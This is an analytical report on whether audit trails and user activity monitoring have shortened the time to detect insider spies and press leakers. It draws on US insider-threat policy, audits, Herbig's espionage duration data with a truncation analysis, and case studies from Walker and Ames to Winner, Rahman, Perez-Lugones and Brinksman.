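# Have digital audit trails shortened the detection of insider espionage and leaks?

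## What audit trails record and how detection time is measured

In this report, an insider is a person with authorised access who takes or discloses information without permission, such as an intelligence analyst who passes documents to a foreign service or an engineer who carries design files to a competitor. American policy uses the word for anyone with authorised access. For most of the twentieth century, insiders carried paper out of buildings, and at best a sign-out sheet showed who had handled it. Computer systems now log who opened, printed or copied a document, and the authorities have caught some recent leakers and spies within weeks.

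Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, began selling secrets to Moscow in 1979 and stayed free until 2001. Reality Winner, a National Security Agency contractor, was in custody in 2017 less than a month after printing the report she leaked. Much of this difference could be because a leak to the press reveals the loss, which a spy would conceal, so audit logs may not be the main reason Winner was caught sooner.

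### What the records hold

An audit trail is a stored record of actions on a computer system, such as log-ins, searches, files opened and pages printed. A typical entry records the account name, action, file, machine and time. The entries for one account might show that its owner logged in at 8.02, searched for the name of a country, opened eleven reports, printed one and copied two to a disc. Mail servers also log senders, recipients and attachments.

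The US federal rules collected in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011) require agencies to give their insider-threat staff several kinds of data from classified networks: user names and aliases, levels of network access, audit data, print logs and records of unauthorised removable media. The staff should also get records from outside the network, including travel records, foreign contact reports, personnel files and building-entry records. Combining them helps because a print log shows only that an account printed something, but a door record can show whether the account's owner was in the building at the time.

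User activity monitoring is the collection and review of what named users do on a system, to flag suspicious conduct. It records more than an ordinary audit trail, which may show only that somebody opened a file. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *How CNSSD 504 Defines UAM* (2017) describes the five minimum capabilities that CNSSD 504, a 2014 directive, sets for every executive agency. An agency should be able to log keystrokes, capture the full content of applications (email, chat, data coming in or going out), take screenshots, follow a document after its name or location changes, and tie all of this to one specific user.

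Some audit data is collected only after someone has a reason to pick a particular user. The federal control for session audits, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *AU-14 Session Audit*, allows authorised staff to select one user's session and record or watch it, including keystrokes and file transfers.

Data-loss prevention software detects or blocks the exfiltration (unauthorised removal) of protected files to outside accounts or devices. It monitors channels such as USB ports, outgoing mail and web uploads, and compares departing files with the labels, keywords or digital fingerprints of protected material. If a file matches, the software stops the transfer or sends a warning. *Insider Risk Programs Are Mostly About Monitoring, Not Culture* (Trent, 2026) describes the typical programme as a mixture of data-loss prevention, software that analyses users' behaviour, and checks for bulk downloads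 before an employee leaves. Government agencies have not always had such tools. A 2015 audit of the US Coast Guard, covered by HSToday, found no software to stop staff from removing sensitive data by email or removable media.

### Alerting, searching and proving

The same log entry can trigger an alert, lead investigators to a suspect or help convict one. Some of these uses are much harder than others, and accounts of individual cases often don't distinguish between them.

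Alerting means that software or a reviewer detects suspicious conduct before anyone knows that information is missing. Usually, the system records how many files a user ordinarily opens, at what hours and on what subjects, and raises an alert when the user departs far enough from that pattern. Other alerts follow fixed rules, such as a warning for any copying to a removable drive. A person then has to decide whether each alert has an innocent explanation.

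Even a rule that rarely errs can produce many false alerts in a large workforce. The US Department of Energy, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons stockpile, had over 13,000 federal employees and over 120,000 contract workers in 2022, according to *Nuclear Security* (2023), a Government Accountability Office audit. If all of them used a monitored network, and a rule wrongly flagged one honest user in a thousand each working day, reviewers would face about 133 false alerts a day, or some 33,000 a year, while looking for what might be one or two real insiders. A stricter threshold reduces false alerts but also misses insiders who copy slowly. An insider whose job requires the stolen documents may never depart from the baseline.

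Searching begins once the organisation knows of a loss. For example, after a newspaper prints a secret report, investigators can search the logs for everyone who opened it. Because the search starts from a known document, it returns a short list. Perhaps forty people opened the report, five of them printed it, and one of those five had emailed a journalist. The search can identify that person even if they never behaved oddly. An agency's records can therefore be excellent for searching but poor for raising alerts, so a fast arrest after a publication is weak evidence that its monitoring raises alerts well.

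The last step is proving the case in court. To prepare for this, American rules have cleared employees sign agreements acknowledging that their network activity is subject to monitoring and could be used against them in criminal, security or administrative proceedings. On-screen banners repeat the warning. A log entry shows what an account did, but prosecutors may still need door records, camera footage or a confession to prove who was using it.

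The official definition of user activity monitoring, in CNSSD 504, combines alerting and searching, since its purpose is “to detect insider threats and to support authorized investigations”. An agency could install everything the directive requires and in practice gain only faster investigations.

Only alerting can directly shorten the time an insider goes unnoticed, because searching and proving start after somebody has noticed. Audit trails can also help indirectly. Employees who know about the logs may decide not to steal anything, and identifying a leaker quickly prevents further leaks. A search for one insider may also expose another, in which case it serves as an alert about the second.

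### The American monitoring requirement and its audits

The government-wide duty to monitor dates from 7 October 2011, when President Barack Obama signed Executive Order 13587. The White House said the proposals came from a committee it set up after WikiLeaks published large collections of American military and diplomatic files. The text in the Federal Register, *Executive Order 13587* (2011), covers every agency that operates or uses a classified computer network. Each must name a senior official, run a programme to detect and prevent insider threats, and assess its own compliance. The order also created the National Insider Threat Task Force, under the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, and gave it a year to write binding minimum standards for the whole executive branch. The order expressly excludes lawful whistleblowing from its aims.

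The standards appeared on 21 November 2012, about six weeks late. Most of the 26 standards concern administration and training. Four deal with monitoring, and the most demanding of these requires the technical capability to monitor user activity on all classified networks. *Insider Threat Minimum Standards* (2021), a one-page chart from the National Insider Threat Task Force, lists monitoring at least one classified network as an intermediate step.

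Auditors have repeatedly found that agencies fall short of that standard. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2015) tested the military services on user activity monitoring and concluded that they did not yet fully comply. It blamed a lack of guidance and consistent resources from the Defense Department's leadership. Monitoring software needs a baseline of normal activity to flag departures from it. When GAO (2015) reviewed the department's programmes, only half of the military components it examined had logged system and user behaviour to build one, according to the Benton Institute's *Watchdog Says Pentagon Needs to Crank Up ‘Insider Threat’ Monitoring*.

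Meeting formal standards does not show that a programme detects threats early, either. The General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, set up a two-person insider-threat team in 2014, and the task force certified in 2017 that the programme met the minimum standards. The agency's inspector general later criticised the programme as reactive and found that the team did not consistently work with other offices to gather threat information in advance, Government Executive (2021) reported. NASA monitors its classified network for anomalous activity, but most of its systems are unclassified and fall outside its insider-threat programme, as SecurityWeek reported of a 2022 audit.

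The most detailed public audit concerns the Energy Department. More than eight years after the department set up its programme in 2014, GAO found that it had not fully implemented seven of the 26 standards, including the monitoring of all classified networks. Officials had not established how many stand-alone classified networks the department had, so they could not tell how large the gap was. They had procedures to follow if an event on an unmonitored network came to light “by other means”, but the department had no alerting of this kind on those networks and depended on somebody else to notice first. Part of the problem was that the official responsible for the programme worked in the security office, while the analysts who handled incidents reported to counterintelligence.

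By May 2026 GAO had closed five of its seven recommendations, mainly because the department rewrote its governing order in December 2024 and put the analysts under the programme's senior official. Two remain partly open, including one on the resources the programme needs to meet the minimum standards. All seven deal with management, so closing them would not show that the department now monitors every classified network.

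None of the 26 standards sets a time limit for a programme to detect an insider, and the annual reports they require do not have to include detection times. An agency could therefore meet every standard without knowing how quickly it detects insiders. Detection times have to be worked out from the dates in individual cases.

### Four dates and two intervals

Four dates describe a case:

- **First unauthorised act:** the day on which the insider first takes or discloses something without permission.
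- **First suspicion:** the day on which the organisation or investigators first suspect either a loss or a person.
- **Identification:** the day on which they establish who is responsible.
- **Arrest:** the day on which the authorities take that person into custody.

The undetected period runs from the first unauthorised act to first suspicion, and the attribution period runs from then until investigators identify the person responsible. The time between identification and arrest is separate from both, because investigators may leave a suspect free for months while they gather evidence.

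The trigger is the event that first alerts investigators, such as a publication, a tip, a border search or a log alert. Investigators may also use a sting, in which an undercover officer poses as the spy's foreign contact.

In an invented example, an analyst prints a secret report on 3 March 2021, takes it home, and does the same every few weeks. On 12 June 2023 a newspaper publishes one of the reports. Investigators search the print logs, identify the analyst on 21 June and arrest the analyst on 26 June. The undetected period is 831 days and the attribution period is nine days, although news stories could truthfully report an arrest within two weeks of publication. The table compares this case with two other versions of the same theft, one in an agency that keeps no logs and one in an agency whose software flags the first printout.

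| Version of the example | First suspicion | Identification | Undetected period | Attribution period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No logs; interviews after publication | 12 June 2023 | 12 December 2024 | 831 days | 549 days |
| Log search after publication | 12 June 2023 | 21 June 2023 | 831 days | 9 days |
| Log alert on the first printout | 5 March 2021 | 8 March 2021 | 2 days | 3 days |

Searching the logs saved 540 days of investigation and left the undetected period exactly where it was. Only the alert changed that figure.

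The date of the first unauthorised act usually comes from charging papers or a guilty plea. Prosecutors charge what they can prove, so the true start may be earlier, and the measured undetected period is often a minimum. The date of first suspicion can also be hard to establish, because an agency may know for years that somebody is betraying its operations without knowing who. Such a case has a fairly short undetected period and a very long attribution period, and searchable records ought to help most in cases like this.

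The question is therefore whether audit trails brought forward the date of first suspicion or whether the early detections have other causes, such as publication by the leaker, a tip from a foreign government, or a border search. The main evidence in each case is what first triggered suspicion. If a log alert or a routine review of access records came first, the audit trail gets credit for the detection. If an article came first and a log search followed, the records can only have shortened the attribution period. A colleague's warning that leads security staff to pull someone's logs counts as a tip, even if the logs then supply all the proof. Some doubt will remain, particularly about covert spies, because court papers can attribute a detection to an audit and omit a secret source who prompted it.

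## How long American spies lasted, 1947 to 2015

Judging whether audit trails have shortened espionage requires knowing how long spies lasted before agencies had them. John Walker and Aldrich Ames, two of the most damaging American spies of the Cold War, each spied for years. Nobody in authority suspected Walker. The CIA had early signs of a serious loss but took years to trace it to Ames.

### Walker and Ames

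Walker, a Navy warrant officer who specialised in communications, began selling cipher secrets to the Soviet Union in January 1968. After he retired from the Navy in 1976, he passed on material that others, including his friend Jerry Whitworth and later his son, took for him. According to the FBI's *The Year of the Spy*, at least a million classified messages were compromised.

Walker's former wife, Barbara, prompted the investigation by telephoning the FBI's Boston office in November 1984, as Andress and Batvinis (2015) recount in *Windflyer*. She had known about the spying almost from the beginning, according to *Decade of the Spy*, a history of American counterintelligence. She had no proof, and the FBI did not take her seriously at first, The Virginian-Pilot (2020) reported. A full investigation began only on 12 March 1985, according to ClearanceJobs (2022), and agents arrested Walker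 on 20 May.

Walker's undetected period was therefore about 16 years and ten months, and his attribution period was at most six months. He thought he might have continued if not for Barbara, according to Naval History Magazine's *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2010). Monitoring might have exposed Whitworth or Walker's son, but after 1976 Walker had no Navy job in which anyone could log his activity.

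Ames was a CIA officer who worked on counterintelligence against the Soviet Union. On 16 April 1985 he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered secrets for $50,000 (We Are The Mighty, 2026). He later named 11 people who were spying for the West (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *CIA turncoat Aldrich Ames, who sold U.S. secrets to the Soviets, dies*, 2026). The FBI arrested him on 21 February 1994 (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case*, 1994).

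The CIA's Soviet agents began to disappear one by one in 1985 as the KGB picked them up, according to *How Aldrich Ames became the US's most damaging double agent* (Burke, 2025). The CIA so had grounds to suspect a loss within months, and most of the eight years and ten months before Ames's arrest belongs to the attribution period.

Walker and Ames both count as long-lasting spies in any table of durations. An early alert would have helped most with Walker, but with Ames, investigators needed a searchable record of who had read the lost agents' files more than they needed an early alert.

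### Durations for 209 people

The fullest public figures come from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center, a Pentagon unit founded in 1986 in response to the Walker case. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017) analysed the center's database of 209 American citizens. Most had been convicted of espionage or a related offence. The rest include people who faced clear evidence but defected, died before trial or received immunity. Herbig used open sources and grouped people by the year they began spying, not the year of arrest.

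The first four columns of figures in the table are Herbig's. "Intercepted" means the authorities stopped the person before any information reached a recipient. The last column shows the figures for long careers recalculated without the intercepted people.

| Began spying | Intercepted | Under 1 year | 1 to 4.9 years | 5 years or more | 5 years or more, without the intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
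| 1947–1979 (68 people) | 6 (9%) | 14 (20%) | 23 (34%) | 25 (37%) | 25 of 62 (40%) |
| 1980–1989 (74 people) | 29 (39%) | 10 (13%) | 16 (22%) | 19 (26%) | 19 of 45 (42%) |
| 1990–2015 (67 people) | 19 (28%) | 14 (21%) | 22 (33%) | 12 (18%) | 12 of 48 (25%) |

The share of long careers fell steadily, from 37% to 26% to 18%, which Herbig calls a heartening finding for counterespionage. But the first drop, from 37% to 26%, is entirely due to the many young enlisted men who tried to sell secrets in the 1980s and were intercepted at once. Their cases raised the total and so reduced the share of long careers. Among people who did pass something, the share who lasted five years was slightly higher in the 1980s than before.

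One such failure was that of Daniel Richardson, a soldier whom the Army had demoted from tank instructor to tool-room manager. According to *Cold War Spies* (Taylor and Snow, 1997), he telephoned the Soviet embassy in Washington to offer defence information, and the FBI intercepted the call. Agents posing as the KGB then met him and collected a training manual and some circuitry from an M-1 tank. An arrest like this is good evidence of how well the FBI watched the embassy, but not of how quickly the Army could detect a spy already at work.

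The last column is the better guide to how long an active spy goes unnoticed, and it shows a fall only after 1990. The share of people intercepted depends heavily on how many incompetent volunteers come forward in a given decade. There is still a case for counting them, since stopping someone on the first attempt is the best possible result.

That fall is based on few people. In the two earlier groups combined, 44 of the 107 people who passed information (41%) lasted five years. At that rate, about 20 of the 48 in the last group would have lasted that long, but only 12 did. Herbig considered the whole dataset too small for anything beyond descriptive statistics.

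The durations also combine the undetected and attribution periods. A nine-year career could mean nine years without suspicion, or one year without suspicion and then eight years of searching for the spy.

### A different mix of cases

A smaller share of the last group committed what Herbig calls classic espionage, which is passing controlled national security information to a foreign government. The share was 78%, compared with 94% and 95% in the first two groups. The rest of the last group were leakers, unregistered foreign agents, or people who broke export controls or stole economic secrets.

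Seven members of the last group released information to the American public, and nobody in the earlier groups did. None of the seven went five years between starting and arrest, according to the dates in Herbig's appendix. Publication reveals that a leak has occurred, so these cases would probably have been short with or without monitoring. Excluding them raises the group's share of long careers from 25% to 29% (12 of 41).

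Many others in the last group worked where no agency's audit trail could record them. About 44% held no current security clearance when they began. Marc Knapp, an unemployed collector of military hardware, tried to sell a fighter jet and other equipment to Iran. He began in December 2009 and was under arrest by July 2010, because an acquaintance already under investigation had pointed the authorities to him and the buyer was an undercover agent. His quick arrest adds to the apparent improvement in detection, but he had no classified network account to monitor.

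The share of attempts and transmissions with the Soviet Union or Russia as the recipient also fell, from 61% in the first group to 49% in the second and 12% in the last. Taylor and Snow suggested in 1997 that an unstable world and fast-changing technology had made long spying operations less useful, and that intelligence services needed quick results. If so, some spying careers became shorter because those services wanted less from each spy, even if the risk of detection stayed the same.

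Timing is an even stronger reason to doubt that audit trails deserve the credit. The order requiring insider-threat programmes across the government dates from October 2011. In Herbig's appendix, 60 of the 67 people in the last group began spying before 2010, and only three began after the order. Agencies kept some computer logs before then, and someone who began in 2005 could have been monitored later, but the figures mostly describe spying that started before the requirement existed.

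### Truncation

The last group also had less time to be caught. The database ends in 2015, so a person who began spying in 2010 could appear in it only if caught within about five years, whereas a person who began in 1970 could appear even after spying for 20 years. This bias, called truncation, makes recent spies seem to have been caught sooner even if detection has not improved.

Suppose that 1,000 people start spying on the same day and that the authorities catch them at a constant rate of 0.1 a year, or roughly a tenth of those still at large. The average spy then lasts 1/0.1 = 10 years. Now suppose that a researcher closes the database after six years:

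- The share still at large is e^(−0.1 × 6), or about 0.549, so the database contains 451 people and omits 549.
- The average duration among the 451 is 10 − (6 × 0.549 / 0.451), or about 2.7 years.
- Only 58 of the 451, or 13%, lasted five years or more. Among the full 1,000 the figure is 607, or 61%.

The researcher would report an average of 2.7 years when the true figure is 10. Although the detection rate never changed, comparing this average with one near 10 from an older group followed for decades would make detection seem to have become almost four times as fast.

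The start and arrest dates in Herbig's appendix show this happening. Of the listed spies who began between 1990 and 2001, authorities had arrested 24 by the end of 2001. Three of the 24 (13%) had gone at least five years between starting and arrest. By 2015 the list included seven more people who had begun in the same period, all of whom had gone more than five years, raising the share to 10 of 31 (32%). A study that stopped in 2001 would have missed seven of the ten long careers.

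The older groups also grew as spies were caught years later. Twelve people who began spying before 1990 were arrested in or after September 2001, including Ana Montes and Kendall and Gwendolyn Myers, who all spied for Cuba. Nobody can yet know how many people later arrests will add to the last group.

A rough calculation suggests how much of the fall could come from truncation alone. At a constant detection rate of 0.18 a year, 41% of spies last at least five years, which matches the two earlier groups combined. If new spies started at an even pace from 1990 to 2015, were detected at that rate, and were counted only if caught by the end of 2015, about 31% of those counted would have lasted that long. The actual figure is 25%, or 29% without the seven leakers.

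So truncation and the arrival of leakers could together explain nearly all of the decline. The calculation is crude, because some spies are much easier to catch than others and real detection rates change over decades. Detection may have become faster, but the figures would look much the same if it had not, so they are poor evidence that monitoring, or anything else, has sped it up.

### What better data would need

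A researcher could give every group the same amount of time by including only people who started at least ten years before the database closed, and comparing durations among those caught within ten years. Recent spies would then no longer look quicker to catch merely because the data ended early. But with data ending in 2015, this would exclude everyone who started after 2005. People who began just after the October 2011 order did not reach ten years until late 2021, so a fair test of the order needs a database that runs well beyond then.

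Newer compilations do not yet fill this gap. Herbig's report was the fourth in a series that started in 1992. The Small Wars Journal reposted it in September 2025, still in the 2017 edition, which covers cases to 2015. *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021) covers 1990 to 2019, but its purpose is to weigh the risk of espionage against the cost of government action to reduce it. Even in data that run to 2019, someone who began spying in 2012 had only seven years to be caught.

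An updated database would be more useful if it recorded when each spy was first suspected and what raised the suspicion, as well as when the spying began and when the spy was arrested. Researchers could then tell whether spies were being suspected sooner or only caught faster once suspected. Some entries would stay blank for years because, as Taylor and Snow point out, governments withhold details of cases to protect their sources and methods.

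Equal windows would still leave out people who are never caught, as does Taylor and Snow's list of 139 American spies. To estimate the true average, researchers would need a list of spies compiled regardless of whether they were caught, such as a foreign service's agent files. Those files usually become available only through a defector or the collapse of a government, often decades late.

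## Reality Winner and later press leakers traced through print and access records

Court papers often show when somebody first suspected a leak and why, which Herbig's database does not record. Prosecutors have described several press leaks almost day by day. Reality Winner and Asif Rahman pleaded guilty. Aurelio Perez-Lugones and Ian Brinksman have been charged but not yet tried, so the account of their conduct below is the government's allegation. According to prosecutors, all four left records on government systems, yet the time from first known act to arrest ranged from 25 days to more than seven months.

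### Winner: six people who printed, one who emailed

Winner worked for a contractor at a National Security Agency site in Georgia. On 9 May 2017 she printed a Top Secret report, dated four days earlier, on Russian hacking aimed at the American election, and carried it out of the building. FBI agent Garrick (2017) wrote in *Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrant* that she sent it to a news outlet a few days later. The Justice Department's *Federal Government Contractor Sentenced for Removing and Transmitting Classified Materials* dates the mailing to 9 May. The undetected period starts on 9 May either way, because she was not authorised to remove the report.

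The outlet was The Intercept. On 30 May its staff contacted the agency about a coming story and supplied a copy of the report. The agency confirmed that the document was genuine and told the FBI on 1 June. Garrick described how the agency traced the copy:

1. The pages looked folded or creased, which suggested that somebody had printed the report and carried it out by hand.
2. An audit of everyone who had opened the report showed that six people had printed it.
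3. An audit of those six people's desk computers showed that only Winner had been in email contact with the outlet.

The FBI applied for and received a search warrant on 3 June, according to the docket list in Stand With Reality's *Original Court Documents*. Agents questioned Winner at her home the same day and arrested her after she admitted printing the report, taking it out and mailing it. Her undetected period was therefore 21 days, and her attribution period was at most four days.

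Because of the creases, the agency looked for people who had printed the report and set aside those who had only read it on a screen. Finding the emails was partly luck. Garrick did not describe their contents, and they may not have concerned the leak. If Winner had never contacted The Intercept from her work computer, investigators would still have had only six people to interview, so the search might have taken days longer but probably not months.

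These records did not alert anyone to the leak. Winner admitted that she had no need to know what was in the report. A record of her printing it existed from 9 May, but nothing in the affidavit suggests that anybody looked at it before The Intercept got in touch three weeks later. If its editors had held the story for a year, she might well have gone unnoticed for that long. She received a sentence of five years and three months.

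### What the printer dots could add

The affidavit does not mention the best-known detail of the Winner case, the pattern of pale yellow dots that many colour laser printers add to every page. Each dot is a fraction of a millimetre across. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, deciphered the version used by Xerox DocuColor printers, a grid of 15 columns and eight rows that repeats across the page. Five columns hold the minute, hour, day, month and year of printing, and four more hold the printer's serial number.

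Each date and time column is a binary number. Seven of its positions are worth 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The eighth is for a check dot, which the printer adds whenever the column would otherwise have an even number of dots, so an even count indicates a mistake.

The Intercept published a scan of the report on 5 June, and the dots were still in it. Yellow dots on white paper are almost invisible, but inverting the image's colours turns the paper black and the dots blue. Robert Graham, a security researcher, did this on the day of publication and entered the pattern into the foundation's decoder, which gave a serial number and a printing time of 6.20 on 9 May 2017. In the DocuColor code, the dots in a column add up to its value, so the day is 8 + 1, the month is 4 + 1, the year, shortened to 17, is 16 + 1, the hour is 4 + 2 and the minutes are 16 + 4. Each of these columns has two dots, so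 each also needs a check dot.

The date Graham decoded from the dots matches the affidavit. But the dots identify a printer and a time, and only someone with the printer's log could use those to identify who printed the document. By the time Graham decoded them, the NSA had already searched its print records and Winner had been in custody for two days.

The agency may also have read the dots. It had a copy from 30 May onward, and Garrick noted that his affidavit left out some of what he knew. If the copy preserved the dots and the six people had printed the report at different times, the dots could have identified Winner's print job without the emails. There is no public evidence that this happened. Even if it did, the dots saved one step in a search that took at most four days. They would matter much more in an office with no print logs, where investigators could use them to trace a page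 to one printer and then ask who had been near it.

### Why publication speeds attribution

Publication reveals the leak and often supplies a copy or exact quotations, so investigators know which document to look up. It also narrows the period they need to check. Whoever leaked the report in Winner's case must have opened it between 5 May, the report's date, and 30 May, when The Intercept supplied its copy, so investigators needed to consider only the people who opened it in those 25 days.

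Repeated leaks shorten the list further. Suppose 5,000 people use a classified network and a random 2% of them open each report. On average, about 100 innocent people would have opened the first leaked report, 2 (5,000 × 0.02²) would also have opened the second, and 0.04 (5,000 × 0.02³) would have opened a third as well. In practice the list shrinks more slowly, because analysts who cover the same subject, such as Iran, tend to open the same reports. It shrinks fastest when the leaker has opened reports outside their own job.

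Publication helped investigators find leakers even before offices kept such logs. Samuel Morison, a Navy intelligence analyst, sent satellite photographs to the British magazine *Jane's Defence Weekly*, which printed them in August 1984. The FBI arrested him on 1 October, about seven weeks after publication. The evidence included a fingerprint on one of the photographs and the ribbon from an office typewriter. Finding Winner took only four days, but Morison was still caught much faster than Walker or Ames. Much of the speed in modern press cases therefore comes from publication, and the logs save some further weeks.

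Publication may, however, come long after the theft, as it did with the CIA hacking tools known as Vault 7. Court papers, like Herbig's database, leave out leakers whom nobody traced, so these cases are a poor guide to how long the typical press leak takes to solve.

### Rahman: the leaks before the leak

Rahman seemed to have been caught nearly as quickly as Winner when his case became public. On 17 October 2024, the CIA analyst printed two Top Secret documents about Israel's plans to strike Iran. Images of them were on social media by the next day. A grand jury indicted him on 7 November, and the FBI arrested him on 12 November as he arrived for work, according to the Justice Department's *Former CIA analyst pleads guilty to transmitting Top Secret National Defense Information* (2025). He was working at the American embassy in Cambodia at the time.

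The records in Rahman's case were unusually precise. Staff opened the documents through an application that made a new PDF each time, gave it its own address and logged the user, according to The Dissenter's *US Prosecutors Unable To Persuade Judge That Accused CIA Leaker Must Stay*. Investigators could therefore compare the images online with the versions that particular users had opened. Prosecutors said that only one user in the entire government had both opened and printed the two documents in the format that appeared online, The Intercept (2024) reported. The search covered a very short time because Rahman removed the documents less than a day after they were created.

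He had tried to conceal what he did. Prosecutors said he deleted 1.5 gigabytes of classified CIA data three days after the leak, and he later admitted destroying a phone and an internet router, but the log entries that identified him remained.

Before Rahman pleaded guilty in January 2025, his lawyer argued that printing such documents was part of his job, because he prepared a briefing book at the embassy that other people could read, according to The Intercept (2024). The objection was sensible, since a print log cannot show who photographed a page afterwards, but the plea settled the point in his case.

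The plea also showed that he had started much earlier. In spring 2024, while still working in Virginia, he printed five documents classified as Secret or Top Secret and took them home, The Spokesman-Review (2025) reported. The Dissenter's *CIA Analyst's Plea Deal Adds Further Intrigue To Espionage Act Prosecution* reports that he admitted carrying them out in a backpack, altering them to hide their source, and giving reproductions to people who had no right to them. He then deleted his copies, brought the printouts back to work and shredded them. In the autumn he took home ten more Top Secret documents, separate from the two that appeared online.

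Rahman's undetected period was about a day measured from 17 October, but somewhere between four and seven months measured from the spring. Either way, his attribution period was at most 20 days, the time from the documents' appearance to his grand jury indictment. Printing the spring documents presumably left records too, but there is no sign that anybody acted on them before October. It is unclear whether investigators later found the earlier batches in the logs or learned of them from Rahman.

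The recipients of the spring documents apparently kept them out of public view, so publication did not expose that leak, and for those months Rahman was in much the same position as a covert spy. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard member, similarly shared secrets in online chat groups for more than a year before he was exposed. Rahman received a sentence of three years and one month in June 2025.

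### Perez-Lugones: stored printouts and a yellow notepad

Perez-Lugones was a system administrator for a government contractor in Maryland and had wide access to classified networks to maintain them. Prosecutors allege that he used this access to find intelligence reports on a foreign country, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) identified as Venezuela, and passed them to a *Washington Post* reporter. In *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41 for Warrants*, FBI agent Johnson (2026) matched five reports with five articles.

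| Report printed or opened | Article published | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 (printed) | 31 October 2025 | 3 days |
| 5 November 2025 (printed) | 11 November 2025 | 6 days |
| 4 December 2025 (printed) | 8 December 2025 | 4 days |
| 5 January 2026 (opened) | 6 January 2026 | 1 day |
| 8 January 2026 (opened) | 9 January 2026 | 1 day |

According to the criminal complaint attached to the affidavit, he took screenshots of the first report, pasted them into a blank Word document and printed it. A log of file names alone would have shown only the innocuous title "Microsoft Word - Document1", but his employer could also retrieve copies of the printed pages, which showed the classified text. One of the four bullet points at the end of the report was illegible because of how he had cropped the screenshot, and the *Post* article quoted the other three. This match is much stronger evidence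 than the dates alone, because many people could have opened the report that week but few would have had a copy with the same bullet point missing.

The FBI had him under physical surveillance from 12 December, so investigators suspected him no later than 45 days after the first cited print and 42 days after the first article. Johnson did not explain what first made them suspect him. A log search after the October article is the most likely explanation, though an alert about an administrator reading intelligence reports outside his duties would also fit. The case isn't evidence for or against alerting until the government discloses which it was.

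Agents watched him from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. every day for any meeting with the reporter, and added a camera outside his home on 17 December. They saw no meetings, but on 7 January he was allegedly seen at his workplace looking back and forth between a classified screen and a yellow notepad as he wrote. He left with a page shortly before 11 a.m., drove home and came back within the hour carrying his phone. The day before, he had allegedly folded about three pages from the notepad and taken them away. An access log could show which report was on his screen, but not that he was copying it by hand.

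The FBI stopped him on 8 January as he came home from work. He unlocked his phone, and agents photographed messages to the reporter that were set to delete after a day. They found a classified report in a lunch box in his car. He had allegedly removed its classification markings at his desk. Prosecutors later said he admitted mishandling classified information, according to CP24's *Possible leaker to Washington Post told officers he ‘mishandled classified information’* (2026).

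IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Contractor Indicted for Allegedly Leaking Classified Documents to Washington Post Reporter* (2026) reported that the contractor allegedly messaged the reporter that he was going quiet "just to see if anyone starts asking questions". A lack of questions would have been weak evidence that he was undetected, since investigators can search logs and retrieve old printouts without questioning a suspect.

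A grand jury indicted him on 22 January on one count of retaining and five of sharing national defence information. He is presumed innocent, and no plea or verdict had become public by early December 2026.

### Brinksman: records without a document

Brinksman, a software developer for a CIA contractor, allegedly leaked without printing or sending a document. The FBI arrested him on 23 October 2026. Prosecutors accuse him of passing the contents of five classified reports to Aída Chávez, a journalist who publishes the Substack newsletter *Capital & Empire*. They describe her as his girlfriend. The articles in question appeared between 11 March and 5 October, according to *DOJ Accuses CIA Contractor Of Leaking To Anti-Imperialist Substack* (Gosztola, 2026).

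Brinksman allegedly opened a report, left the secure area where phones were not allowed, fetched his phone from his car, called Chávez with his notes and went back to work. No single system would have recorded all of this. Investigators combined database logs, building-access records, phone records and emails, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026).

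They also checked who had visited the newsletter from the government facility between March and October, and found at most six people. Only Brinksman had opened all five reports and viewed all five articles. This reasoning resembles the last step in the Winner case and has the same weakness as a general method, since it would miss a leaker who read the articles only at home.

The evidence made public so far is circumstantial. Poulson (2026) reported in *CIA contractor granted pre-trial release due to lack of “fact-based evidence”* that prosecutors acknowledged at a bail hearing on 27 October that they had found no paper copies of classified documents at his home. Searches of his devices had barely begun. The phone records list more than 800 calls or attempted calls between the two in 2026, nearly three a day up to the arrest. At that rate, a call on the day he read a report proves little.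 A pattern of calls within minutes of his leaving the secure area after reading each report would be better evidence. But an FBI agent could not tell the court whether the pair's calling pattern changed on the days of the alleged leaks.

The magistrate judge ordered the contractor's release on conditions, and a district judge upheld the order the next day (Gosztola, 2026, *CIA Contractor Facing Espionage Act Charge Is Out On Bail*). His public defender declined to comment on the charge at the time of his arrest (Trotta, 2026, *US accuses government contractor of leaking classified info to girlfriend's Substack*).

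### From days to seven months

In the table, "Suspect known by" gives the date by which investigators must have suspected the person, though they may have done so earlier.

| Person | First known act | Outlet's contact or first publication | Suspect known by | Arrest | Contact or publication to suspect, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 9 May 2017 | 30 May 2017 | 3 June 2017 | 3 June 2017 | 4 days |
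| Rahman | Spring 2024 | 18 October 2024 | 7 November 2024 | 12 November 2024 | 20 days |
| Perez-Lugones (alleged) | 28 October 2025 | 31 October 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 8 January 2026 | 42 days |
| Brinksman (alleged) | By 11 March 2026 | 11 March 2026 | 10 October 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 213 days |

Investigators had access logs in every one of these cases, so the logs alone cannot explain a range from four days to 213. The difference also depended partly on how much the journalist or publisher revealed. The Intercept took Winner's report to the agency that wrote it, and the agency had only to check its records. The Rahman documents appeared online with their classification markings, in a format that investigators could match to individual users. The *Post* articles contained quotations but no images of the pages that Perez-Lugones allegedly printed. If prosecutors are right about Brinksman,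 his notes left no printout to trace, and a list of people who had opened one report would not have singled him out. Investigators may have needed to compare several articles before they could narrow the list to one person.

Some of the delay comes after investigators have a suspect. The FBI watched Perez-Lugones for 27 days before arresting him, and another article appeared during that time. Law enforcement examined a notebook on Brinksman's desk on 10 October and found the corners torn from several pages, but the arrest came 13 days later. Winner confessed in her first interview, so her case had no such gap.

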